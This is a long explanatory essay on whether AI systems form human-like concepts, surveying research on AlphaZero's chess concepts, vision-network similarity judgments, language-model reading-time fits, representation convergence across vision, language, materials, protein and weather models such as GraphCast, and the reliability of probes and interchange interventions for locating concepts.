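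One of the surviving concepts involves giving up material for a long-term advantage. In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This trades nine points for six by the usual count, but White is better because of the earlier pawn move and would be losing without it. Strong players know each part of the plan, but the grandmaster was surprised by their combination in that position.

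Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn such concepts from examples. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterwards. All four improved. The largest gain was five more puzzles out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

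The grandmasters' improvement may not come entirely from learning the concepts. After seeing several surprising solutions, a player may start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They tested the AI student against training on randomly chosen positions, which helped less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who all studied positions chosen for particular concepts.

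Successful teaching also doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the direction the method found, because the student and the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, and the direction served only to select them. The novelty measure is also limited, because people may not play everything they know. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857, about 5 percent fewer. This suggests that AlphaZero's play contains patterns that human play lacks, but a grandmaster might know such a pattern and avoid it, for example because it is too risky against a human opponent with little time left.

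Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies concepts and how it combines them. It puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. That would fit the probe results, in which material remains detectable but Stockfish's way of scoring it becomes less so. The set of human concepts also isn't fixed. If people can learn a machine's concept from a few dozen examples, they can narrow the gap by learning.

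### Similarity judgments at several levels of abstraction

No formula defines "animal" the way formulas define chess concepts, but psychologists can infer how people organize such concepts by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can give a vision network the same test by comparing its internal representations of the three pictures, finding the most similar pair, and counting the remaining picture as its choice. Random guessing would match a human answer a third of the time.

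Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected human answers for three kinds of picture triplet. Coarse triplets contain pictures from broadly different categories, fine triplets contain pictures from a single category, and boundary triplets have two pictures from one category and one from another. Some of the networks had learned to assign labels, others to match pictures with text or write captions, and others to find structure in unlabelled images. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after retraining on human-like judgments.

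| Kind of triplet | Original networks | Retrained networks | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| coarse | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| fine | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original networks differed most from people on the coarse triplets. One network trained to label images did barely better than chance on them, although networks of this type were close to the human level on boundary triplets. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. As in the ward example, the task determined which distinctions were useful. A network can label lizards and lemons correctly without knowing that lizards and fish are both animals.

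A retrained network can score above the level of agreement among people because its answers are compared with the majority's choice. If 70 percent of people choose one picture, a typical person matches the majority 70 percent of the time, while a network that always picks the majority's choice matches it every time. A score above the human level therefore doesn't mean a network understands the categories better than people do.

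To retrain the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to the representations of a large pretrained network, using 4.7 million human judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects. The adjusted network's choices matched people's on 61.7 percent of test triplets, close to an estimated maximum of 66.7 percent. The researchers then used this network to label ten million new triplets and trained the other networks to reproduce its answers.

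The affine map is a very simple function, so it could succeed only if the pretrained network already contained most of the information needed to reproduce human judgments. The network's own measure of similarity didn't emphasize that information. A concept can therefore be recoverable from a network whose categories look alien when one compares its representations directly.

The retrained networks also became better at other tasks. They improved on 32 of 40 tests of classifying images after seeing one example of each class. They coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image, and their accuracy on photographs chosen to mislead image classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human-like organization helped them, so the original networks still lacked some of the concepts that help people generalize, rather than having moved beyond human concepts to something more useful. This places them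 on the rising part of the conjectured curve.

Two more capable systems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well on the human judgments as the better of the original vision networks, or slightly better, but well below the retrained ones. Greater general capability brought little extra agreement with people, even though these systems also learn from vast amounts of human text. But the study didn't vary capability alone, so it can't separate the effect of capability from that of training. Agreement on odd-one-out questions also doesn't establish that a network relies on the human category for other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because human judgments vary between individuals and cultures and contain contradictions.

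Some evidence suggests that networks converge on the features they share with people. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain activity measured with functional MRI. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This supports the idea of a shared core, but it also means that this measure of similarity is insensitive to nearly everything else in the network, including any concepts that people don't have.

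Agreement also depends on the stage of processing. *MAME* reports that people and vision models agree on higher-level image features but differ in low-level processing. This doesn't contradict the poor results on coarse triplets, because "higher-level" here means later stages of visual processing, not broader categories.

### Compression and human reading times

Researchers can test this question with language models, varying training data and model size separately. The test assumes that people have to simplify what they hear and read. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground, which someone might remember as "big scary dog near kids". The shorter version takes less memory and keeps what matters for deciding what to do. A language model with room for far more detail has less need to drop the breed and the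 color.

The paper compares how people and language models balance compression against meaning, but it describes its measures as an incomplete proxy for human abstraction and reasoning. Knowing this balance also isn't enough to identify a concept, because the nurse's and the pharmacy's categories have the same balance but are nearly useless for each other's purpose.

Reading times let us compare a model's predictions with a person's more directly. People tend to slow down at words they didn't expect. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the preceding text, and the word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. A word with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprisal, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has ten. If a model's predictions resemble a reader's, surprisal should help predict where the reader slows down.

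*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) describes earlier work that consistently found that models better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. Larger models broke this pattern, as the paper's title indicates. Oh and Schuler (2023) investigated why in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* by varying model size and the amount of training text.

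Oh and Schuler found that, for most model sizes then in use, language models' expectations matched human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With more training, the models' expectations diverged from those of human readers. Smaller models that Oh and Schuler trained themselves also reached a point after which the match worsened as they got better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler attribute the poorer match of large models mainly to the amount of training data. A model also needs a certain minimum size to acquire human-like expectations.

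Two billion tokens is roughly 1.5 billion English words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day about 34 years to read. The peak therefore comes at an amount of text that a devoted reader might conceivably cover in a lifetime. This may be a coincidence, but the decline afterwards is easy to understand, because a model trained on thousands of occurrences of a rare surname assigns it a high probability after the matching first name, while most readers hesitate over it.

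Differences in memory probably also contribute. According to *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, the language model GPT-2 failed to predict how much readers slow down at the main verb of a deeply nested sentence, such as "The nurse that the doctor that the patient thanked trusted left." In English and Japanese texts, models with restricted access to earlier words, a limit similar to that of human memory, underpredicted reading times less than unrestricted models did.

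These experiments show a clear rise and fall, but in expectations about words. A model may predict a surname easily and still represent "person" or "family" much as readers do. It may also represent which words surprise readers even when it predicts those words easily, just as Wentworth's hypothetical AI could predict which pages people will skip even if those pages aren't hard for it. Testing this would require looking for a variable that tracks readers' expectations separately from the model's own.

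### Whether the match rises and then falls

There is fairly broad evidence that systems become more human-like as they become more capable. AlphaZero's chess concepts and the reading-time studies show this, and the retrained vision networks fit the pattern too. A later decline in similarity is clear for reading times but only partial for chess, where it affects a few of Stockfish's scores while many other concepts stay readable at strengths far beyond human play.

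Even the partial fall in chess may have little to do with outperforming people, because much of it occurs between the middle and the end of the network. Networks that do not outperform people show the same pattern. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, one family of vision models trained on images with text agreed best with human behavior in its middle layers, while the convolutional networks agreed best in their final layer. The paper notes a parallel in language models, whose middle layers encode grammar most robustly. A network's last layers have to prepare its output, which may require different variables from those that describe the input. The conjecture would be supported only if a human concept became less readable at every layer as the system improved, even to probes more flexible than linear ones.

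The conjecture also assumes that systems improve their concepts along a single path that includes human concepts. One critic proposes comparing networks with young children to test this. If networks form odd categories only because they lack data or computing power, children, who also know little, should form similarly odd ones. If children and networks instead make different mistakes, different sets of concepts are possible at the same low level of ability, and perhaps at high levels too. A system could then surpass people without ever having human concepts.

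A single system may also represent some concepts more finely than others. A third of them might be cruder than ours, a third about the same and a third more refined. An average would hide this variation. If probes score 0.9 on ninety relevant concepts and 0.1 on another ten, the average is a reassuring 0.82, but someone whose goal depends on one of those ten concepts would be unable to read it reliably.

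## Do models of molecules, genomes and weather form human-scale concepts?

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people had already written captures and checkmate into the rules. Scientific models learn from data much further from everyday life than photographs and text. A weather model trains on numbers such as the temperature, wind and pressure at points on a grid. The data don't include the word "hurricane" or the outline of one, so if the model forms a variable for hurricanes, it can't have copied the concept from human text or pictures. Such models therefore give the most direct test of whether coarse concepts emerge from fine data. The concepts at issue are mostly scientists' concepts. A higher-level unit here is one that spans many of a model's inputs, as a storm spans many grid points.

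### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim that neural networks converge comes from research on vision and language models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and larger networks trained on more data recover more of the reality that produced them.

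Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions. Their hypothesis resembles the convergence claim in Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't include his claim that the shared summaries are human concepts.

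Two networks may represent the same item with lists of numbers of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. Instead, they compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that belong to the same picture-caption pairs in both sets. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks score about 0.01, and networks with identical sets of neighbors score 1.

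Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. But the similarity score between vision and language models reached only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbors matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

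### What the similarity scores measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that researchers' measurements inflated the reported convergence. Networks that store more numbers per item show more similarity by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match.

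Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeating the whole comparison with captions shuffled so that they no longer matched their pictures, then counting only similarity above this chance level. The correction lowered the correlation between language ability and one measure of the overall arrangement of items from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbor measure.

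The meaning of the nearest-neighbor score depends on the number of items. Suppose two networks sort pictures into the same 100 categories but arrange the pictures within each category in unrelated ways. With 1,100 pictures, 11 per category, the ten nearest neighbors of any picture are the other ten in its category, so the score is 1. With 1.1 million pictures, each network's ten nearest neighbors come from the 10,999 others in the category, and the score falls to about 0.001. The networks are the same in both cases, but the larger collection tests whether they agree on finer distinctions within each category.

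In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a drop of this kind in real networks. The score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose neighbors from to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable if the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection, and scores between networks of the same type stayed stable even without that adjustment. A vision network might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap. They interpret the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction as the same overlap in broad categories.

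This is encouraging if a system needs to share only coarse categories such as "car" or "patient", but it offers little support for goals that depend on distinctions within a category, such as between a comfortable patient and a sedated one.

Similarity scores also leave open what a network's internal states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that they can't resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a state that is active during hurricanes may represent hurricanes, or it may represent "hurricane or any other strong rotation". If the two nearly always occur together in the data, correlations can't show which one the state represents. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to account for how networks use their representations in tasks.

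### The origin of the training data

One critic of the convergence hypotheses objects that the networks compared were all trained on data from the same human-scale world. Photographs mostly show objects of a size people can see and handle, from angles people choose, and captions describe what people find worth mentioning. Networks trained on such data may agree because of what people selected, rather than because any capable mind would represent the world that way. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning. They also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and say that a specialized system, such as a predictor of protein structure, may use shortcuts that don't reflect reality.

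A defender of convergence can answer that the data only need to be more diverse. A system that learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as photographs would no longer be confined to one scale. The critic replies that people designed the instruments behind all these datasets and decided what to record. More datasets would give a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, but another kind of observer might form a different picture. The critic grants that convergence may still hold across a wide range of scales and subjects that matter to people.

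The reply applies to weather models too. They typically learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. Meteorologists chose its variables and its grid, so a network trained on it starts with human concepts such as pressure and humidity. But the data don't label the storms that meteorologists define in terms of those variables. Scientific data can't show what a mind with entirely different instruments would learn, but they can show whether a network forms higher-level units from the lower-level ones that people supplied.

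### Convergence among models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of symbols, others take the positions of its atoms in space, and a few are general language models. The study compares the last hidden layer of each model, which avoids inflating the similarity scores by searching for the best pair of layers.

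The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. Representations in models that take molecules as strings also resembled those in models that take atomic positions, and the similarity exceeded the highest values found between vision and language models. A string doesn't record a molecule's shape, but the small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which their chemical bonds largely determine. The models also used a similar number of independent variables to represent the same data, about five for the small molecules and about ten for a more varied set of materials.

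Many of the models that take atomic positions learned to reproduce energies from the same kind of quantum-mechanical calculation, which probably accounts for some of their agreement. These shared targets can't explain all of the agreement, because the string models didn't train on those energies. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different training data.

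Models can agree because they all miss the same things. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large molecules unlike those most of them had trained on, nearly all performed poorly, yet they represented almost the same information. Their representations had collapsed into a form that lacked important chemical detail. Edamadaka and colleagues therefore look for models that both perform well and agree with other good models.

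The study also compares models only with one another and doesn't test whether any of them has a variable for "ring", "metal" or another unit that chemists use. It supports the claim that different systems learn similar summaries, but doesn't show whether those summaries are human concepts.

### Whether a good predictor has learned the mechanism

A model can predict well and agree with other models without having learned the mechanism behind its data. For example, a model could predict a single planet's position for centuries by storing the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit, along with the planet's timing, without any variable for gravitational force.

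*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes the inductive bias probe, a test of how a model generalizes. The researcher repeatedly fits the trained model to small artificial datasets that obey a candidate theory, then examines how it extends each one to new cases. Someone who trained a model on planetary orbits might hope it favors functions that follow Newtonian mechanics.

For example, suppose the task is to predict the sun's force on a planet, and the data give a force of 1 at distance 1 and 1/4 at distance 2. At distance 3, a learner that favors Newton's law will predict 1/9, while one that favors straight lines will predict −1/2, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. Both fit the data perfectly, so only a prediction at a new distance can distinguish them.

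The materials models fail on unfamiliar molecules, which is a reason to apply tests of this kind to them. A model that had learned the general laws of chemical bonding should keep the important details when the molecules get larger. Similarly, a variable that matches a scientific concept on familiar data may stop matching it when the model is given a new task.

### Proteins and genomes

Proteins give some evidence that models learn coarse structure from fine data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Some models receive only the sequence, while others receive the folded structure. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the two kinds agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models. This fits earlier evidence that large sequence models learn constraints on folding from sequences alone.

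Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find particular units in a model. This second network rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) cites several studies that applied this method to protein models, including Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM, as evidence that the models learn and use biologically relevant concepts. A feature could match any of the units biologists have named, which range in size from a single binding site to a domain, a part of the protein chain that folds on its own and often contains a hundred or more amino acids.

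Genomes also contain regularities at many sizes, and a model could discover one of them, the gene, without labels. DNA is a string of four letters, and cells read the protein-coding parts in groups of three. Three of the 64 possible groups mark the end of a protein, so one of these would turn up about every 21 groups in a random string. A bacterial gene can run for 300 groups without one. The probability of that happening by chance from a given starting point is less than one in a million. A model that has to predict the next letter therefore benefits from a variable for "inside a gene". A particular model might not form such a variable, though, since it might get similar results from many local cues.

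### Storms inside a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. The model represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points. Each point has 512 numbers, which the network updates in 16 layers. A point stands for about 12,500 square kilometres, so a storm with gales up to 250 kilometres from its centre covers about 16 points.

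MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast's eighth layer and compared the features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of cyclone points that the feature covers with the share of its active points that lie in cyclones. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best of the layer's 512 original numbers scored 0.01. Cyclones occupy only about one point in 10,000, so a feature active at random would score at most about 0.0002. GraphCast therefore spreads the information about cyclones over many numbers, but a single pattern among them recovers much of it.

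Changing the feature also changed GraphCast's forecast. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened the feature during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, the predicted storm became stronger, and when they weakened it, the storm became weaker. With moderate changes, the storm kept roughly the same path, and its wind and pressure stayed in physical balance. The largest increase produced a runaway storm that could not occur in nature. MacMillan and Ouellette note, however, that a feature mostly active around hurricanes could just be a detector of strong rotation.

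Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined how GraphCast represents different properties of the same storm, using 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. One feature matched cyclones' positions far better than any other, scoring 0.51 against 0.20 for the next best. But the correspondence was spread across many features. Liu and colleagues calculated that this spread was equivalent to about 19 equally important features for position, 60 for the pattern of pressure and 703 for intensity. Some features matched both position and pressure, so GraphCast had neither one variable for everything about a cyclone nor a separate variable for each property.

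The individual features changed when Liu and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. Over five such runs, the best feature's score for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The pattern of many features with some overlap recurred in all five runs and in all 16 layers. In the second half of the network, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its present position. The later position is more useful for predicting the next state, which the network has to do, whereas a person who sees a cyclone on a map usually thinks of where it is now.

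These results show which features correspond to cyclones, but they don't establish which ones GraphCast relies on. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested this for features associated with two processes that drive cyclones, rising moist air and rotation near the ground. In seven storms that strengthened quickly, they reduced one feature at a time to its normal level for calm weather. This shrank the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the moist-air feature and 3.0 for the rotation feature. Features that were active equally often but had no link to storms changed it by less than 0.1.

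Gu and Last also strengthened the two features, because GraphCast tends to underestimate such storms. With the best setting for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51 percent for the moist-air feature and 42 percent for the rotation feature. But finding the best setting required knowing how the storm had turned out. When they chose the setting for each storm using the other storms, the rotation feature still reduced the median error from 6.4 to 2.5 hectopascals, while the moist-air feature increased it to 7.4. The same change to a feature can therefore have different effects in different storms, even when the feature has a clear physical association.

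One of the most important features Gu and Last found has no meteorological meaning. It is active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, even when they rotate the atmosphere to different longitudes. Removing it increased the two-day forecast error by 19 percent on a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was tied to land made almost no difference. Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might carry information between regions, although a preliminary test did not support this.

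All of these weather results come from the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied mechanistic interpretability methods extensively to weather models, so it is unclear whether other weather models represent storms the same way.

### Units that nobody supplied

GraphCast received no storm labels, but it developed features that track cyclones and affect its forecasts of them. This is good evidence that higher-level units can appear when nobody supplies them. The theory of natural latents suggests why. The wind on one side of a cyclone and the pressure on the other are related through the storm, and either one gives some information about its position and strength.

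Sea ice could be a stronger case, because it isn't among the variables that GraphCast receives or predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature that tracks the extent of Arctic ice over the year and another that tracks Antarctic ice. They suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from its effects on the atmosphere, but they show only a correlation. A feature that responded to very cold air near the surface would also spread in winter and retreat in summer. A better test would use years when the ice edge was far from its usual place for the season, and check whether the feature matched the actual ice edge or the usual seasonal pattern.

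Some apparent discoveries reflect the data rather than anything the model learned. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on an untrained version of GraphCast with random weights. The resulting features also had daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data contain them. But the untrained network's most active features mainly picked out fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's corresponded much more closely to weather patterns.

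The labels also add bias because they use human concepts and boundaries. Liu and colleagues count a point as part of a cyclone if it lies within the radius of winds of at least 34 knots. A feature that tracked every storm perfectly but covered a circle with twice that radius, and therefore four times the area, would have an F1 score of only 2 × 1/(1 + 4), or 0.4. A score near 0.5 can come from a poor detector of cyclones or from an excellent detector of a slightly different unit. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the leading feature was weak while the storm was young and matched it best, with a score of 0.85, when the storm was powerful. GraphCast might represent well-organized storms rather than everything that meteorologists call a cyclone.

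Counting the features that match known labels has the same bias as probing AlphaZero, because it finds only concepts that people already have. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features they recognize. A feature without a label might be noise, a fragment of a familiar concept or a real unit that nobody has named. Scientists don't even have a single definition of a coherent structure in a moving fluid. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that some definitions are based on how material moves together, and others on how well a description compresses the flow or how predictable it is. The share of features with labels therefore measures only how much of a model people can currently describe, so we can't infer from it how much of the model's ontology is human.

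Liu and colleagues suggest working in the opposite direction, starting from a model's own features and asking which aspects of an event they reveal. Gu and Last's methods could help sort these features. Rotating the atmosphere separates features that move with the weather from those tied to the mesh, and removing a feature shows whether the forecast depends on it. If an unlabeled feature moved with the weather and removing it made forecasts worse, it would be a good candidate for a unit that the model uses and meteorologists lack.

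## How can a human concept be located inside a model?

MacMillan and Ouellette started from a weather model's features and looked for concepts that matched them. Someone who wants to monitor a system or give it a goal must instead start with a concept, such as "comfortable", and find a translation map for it. Researchers use probes to test whether a concept can be recovered from the model and interventions to test whether the model uses it. Both methods can seem to succeed even when nothing in the model corresponds to the concept.

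### Probes and their controls

Researchers could look for the concept "comfortable" in a hospital system by using a probe, the kind of simple map that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's layers. They could ask nurses to label several thousand patient records, run each record through the system and save the values from one layer. They would then fit the probe to most of the records and test it on the rest.

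Only a linear probe's accuracy on the test records can show that it has found a real regularity, because it can fit the training records without finding one. If a layer has 4,096 values, the probe can reproduce any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 records, even labels from coin flips, unless the records line up in a special way. With 8,194 records, it can still reproduce half of all possible labelings.

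Even then, the probe may be computing the concept itself instead of reading it from the system. Suppose the layer only copies the patient's heart rate and a video of the face. A large probe could learn to judge comfort from these and do well on new patients, although the system has no variable for comfort. One control, used in the AlphaZero study, is to train the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network. Another, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, measures how much a probe can memorize. In a hospital version, each patient would get a random label that stays the same across all of that patient's records. If the probe scores 92 percent on comfort and 90 percent on the random labels, its comfort score may come mostly from recognizing patients.

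*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) lists other remedies, such as measuring the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. According to the paper, researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. The right complexity depends on how networks encode concepts, which is what the probes were supposed to reveal.

A recoverable concept also needs a map that works in new situations, so some test records should differ in kind from the training records. For example, researchers could train a comfort probe on awake patients and test it on sedated ones. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), a linear probe trained in one context makes fewer errors in another when the directions that correspond to the concept in a layer align more closely across the two contexts. In practice, this alignment can rise and fall during the model's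 training, and it seldom becomes perfect.

Suppose comfortable and uncomfortable awake patients lie, on average, two standard deviations from the probe's boundary, on opposite sides. The probe then classifies 97.7 percent of them correctly. If the direction for sedated patients is at 60 degrees to the direction for awake patients, and everything else is equal, sedated patients lie on average only one standard deviation from the boundary, and accuracy falls to 84 percent. If the angle is 90 degrees, accuracy falls to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

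### Interchange interventions

A probe that passes all these tests still doesn't show that the network uses the concept. An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of a network's internal state from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as the concept requires. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the example of two-digit addition. A person who adds 27 and 64 carries a one into the tens column, and a language model that adds correctly might have a variable for this carry. The test has five steps:

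1. Write the human procedure as a small causal model. Add the ones digits, set "carry" to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, then add the carry to the tens digits.
2. Choose a base problem and a source problem. The base can be 27 + 64, which has a carry of 1, and the source 18 + 11, which has a carry of 0.
3. Solve the base problem by the human procedure, but with the carry from the source. The tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer changes from 91 to 81.
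4. Run the network on the source problem and save the part of its state that might hold the carry. Then run it on the base problem, overwrite the same part with the saved values, and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the network answers 81.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of problems, and the share of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. The test applies the two-route comparison from causal abstraction to a trained network. It is safer than editing the state by hand because the copied values come from a real input, but combining them with the rest of the base state may create a state that no real input produces.

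A single unit often isn't enough to hold a concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that receives two pairs of numbers and determines whether the pairs have the same status, meaning that the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. One hidden unit holds the amount by which the first pair's first number exceeds its second, or zero if it doesn't. Another holds the reverse. The numbers in the first pair are equal when these two units are equal. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the source input begins with (0, 1). Copying both units' values from the source run into the base run makes the network treat the first pair as a mismatch, as it should. Copying only the first unit's value changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.

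In a large network, a concept may involve many units that also help represent other concepts. Researchers therefore use a conversion called an alignment map to express a layer's values in new coordinates, swap one or more of these coordinates between two inputs, and convert back. Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map to rotations and adjusts the rotation until swaps change the output as they would if the model followed the human procedure. Because researchers fit the rotation to produce this result, only pairs of inputs that they didn't use in the search can count as evidence.

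### Maps that do the work themselves

Even a small change of coordinates can introduce a variable that the system never computes as a separate step. Geiger and colleagues give another circuit for the matching task, where the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. This circuit has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer, but none for the second pair. The two variables together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible map can replace the answer variable with "the second pair matches", and interventions on the new variable have all the right effects.

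Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the map, this kind of reinterpretation works for any network and any procedure that solves the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every input leaves a different state in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the procedure's steps.
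- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each input produces a different state, so the map can identify the input from the state and carry out the human procedure itself. After a swap, it can output a state that makes the network give the required answer. This works regardless of how the network itself solves the task, which is the same problem that definability has.

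Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, in one experiment using a three-layer network and a larger version of the matching task. With a rotation, the variables for the two matches were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network computes them early and then combines them. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

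Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The human procedure for this task uses a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the procedure with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the procedure with it nearly perfectly from the start of training. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only on the fully trained model, and the map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

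Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps would miss any concept that a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are. Sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps find concepts whether or not the network uses them, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map a gain in accuracy justifies.

Harder tests of generalization partly address this problem. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new kinds of input. A map that keeps working on unfamiliar names, patients or wards is therefore much better evidence than one that only works on a random sample of familiar cases.

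### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the maps to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine an English language model with an extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this unit. The same layer has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can make the model seem to choose verbs by gender, even though it doesn't.

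Let g be the extra unit, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be the position along the verb direction, where negative values produce "is" and positive values "are". Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1. The state can also be described by g and m = n − 1.5g, a reversible linear change of coordinates. For "the man", g is −1 and m is 0.5. Replacing g with the +1 from "the woman" while keeping m at 0.5 gives n = m + 1.5g = 2, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but the change of coordinates created that connection.

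Sutter and colleagues call a false match of this kind a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output, although the network doesn't connect them. They found one for the gender rule in a Pythia model with one billion parameters and one for the carry in a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion. A rotation alone had failed to align the carry, but adding a free linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates aligned it.

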